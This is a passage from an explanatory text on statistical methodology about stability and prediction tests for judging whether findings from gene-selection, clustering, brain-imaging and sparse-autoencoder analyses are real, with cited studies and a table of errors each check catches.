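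This defence can become too convenient, because an analyst disappointed by unstable genes can try pathways, then broader biological processes, until something recurs. Large groups also recur more easily by chance. Analysts should therefore fix the groups before the reruns and, as a control, measure how often random gene lists of the same length lead to the same pathways. Without that control, agreement between pathways is open to the objection that Venet and colleagues raised about genes.

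A true finding can also fail to recur because it is weak. Suppose a feature has a real effect, estimated at 2.5 standard errors from zero on the full data, and the analyst selects features that are at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The feature passes on the full data. Standard errors are larger in a half-sample, so the estimate there is only about 1.8 standard errors from zero on average, and the feature passes in about 40% of half-samples. Stability selection with a threshold of 0.6 would drop it. This may be a reasonable trade-off for fewer false discoveries, but the low frequency doesn't show that the effect is absent.

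Stability is therefore necessary for truth only when the analyst describes the finding at the right level, the reruns have enough data to detect it, and the perturbation suits the claim.

### Combining reruns with a prediction test

Allen and colleagues recommend a procedure that checks recurrence and prediction together. It uses repeated data-splitting:

1. Randomly split the records into a training set and a test set, for example 70% and 30%.
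2. Run the whole interpretation procedure on the training set and record the finding.
3. Still using only the training set, build a predictive model from that finding. For feature selection, this is a model that uses only the selected features.
4. Measure the model's error on the test set.
5. Repeat with new random splits.
6. Average the findings, which gives selection frequencies, and average the errors.

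The frequencies show variance, which is how much the finding depends on the particular sample. The errors help reveal bias, where the model is wrong in the same way every time. In the example with x₁ and x₂, linear correlation would select x₂ in almost every split, but the test error would be nearly as large as if the analyst had ignored both features.

The two averages are most useful together. If a finding recurs but predicts badly, the model probably doesn't fit. If the findings keep changing but all predict well, they may be interchangeable, as near-copies are, and the analyst should try grouping them. If they keep changing and predict badly, they are probably noise.

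Allen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had used this approach but had not seen anyone set it out explicitly. Brain imaging had a similar method much earlier. *Optimizing Preprocessing and Analysis Pipelines for Single-Subject fMRI* describes NPAIRS, a method that splits one person's brain scans into two halves and makes a map of brain activity from each. The correlation between the two maps measures reproducibility. The analyst also uses each half to predict what the person was doing during the scans in the other half, then chooses the analysis that does well on both measures. Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda (2017), in *Sparsity Is Better with Stability*, studied the effect of choosing between brain-decoding models by stability as well as accuracy.

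More recent work adds error control. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* looks for surface proteins that can be predicted from a cell's gene activity. It runs a prediction test on each of 50 random splits and combines the results in a way that limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. Plain averages of frequencies and errors don't provide this limit.

Adding a prediction test doesn't catch every mistake:

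| Mistake | Do reruns reveal it? | Does the prediction test reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding comes from sampling noise | Usually | Usually | More data |
| The model has the wrong form, such as a straight line for a curve | No | Usually | A more flexible model |
| The procedure always names the same useless features | No | Yes | Shuffled data |
| The clustering has too few clusters | Often not | Often not | A search for stable splits inside each cluster |
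| A feature stands in for the real cause | No | No | An experiment |
| Almost any set of features would predict as well | Not always | Not without a comparison | Random sets of the same size |
| The sample is unusual | No | No | Data from elsewhere |

For clustering, the prediction test adds less than it seems to. Allen and colleagues demonstrated it separately from the reruns, on book chapters by four authors and on the PANCAN tumours. They trained a random forest on the training set's clusters and used it to label the test set. Its labels closely matched a fresh clustering of the test chapters. The match was weaker for the tumours because two of the five clusters were hard to tell apart. Consensus clustering also showed confusion between those two clusters.

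The two checks agree because they measure nearly the same thing. Comparing clusters from a training set with clusters from a test set is itself a test of stability. If k-means with K = 2 merges the same two of three real clusters in both sets, the forest will learn the merged cluster easily, and its predictions will match the test-set clusters. Rewolinski and Yu also recommend checking clusters against subject knowledge, which at least brings in information from outside the data.

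Good predictions from sparse autoencoders can be misleading too. A natural test for these models is how well they reconstruct activity they haven't seen. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43% with about the same reconstruction score.

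It is also unclear how small the test error has to be. Allen and colleagues point out that a model with a few selected features often can't fairly be compared with one that uses all of them. It would be better to compare a model that uses ten selected features with models that use ten random ones on the same splits. The selected features should do clearly better. On the breast cancer data, many published signatures would have failed this comparison.

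Every test set in this procedure comes from the same source as the training set, so a bias in how one hospital chose its patients affects both. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* criticizes Venet and colleagues on this point for using a single group of patients to test three signatures unrelated to cancer, one of them taken from a study of social defeat in mice. It argues that a random signature that does well in one group should fail in others. It also describes signatures tuned so closely to one group that they seemed to separate patients whose risks differed more than twentyfold, but were useless in other groups.

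Outside data are a strong test, but one extra group of patients may not be enough. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports an experiment with more than five million random gene signatures. After correction for multiple tests, 1,138 of them were significantly associated with patients' outcomes in each of three separate groups, but none was significant in a fourth.
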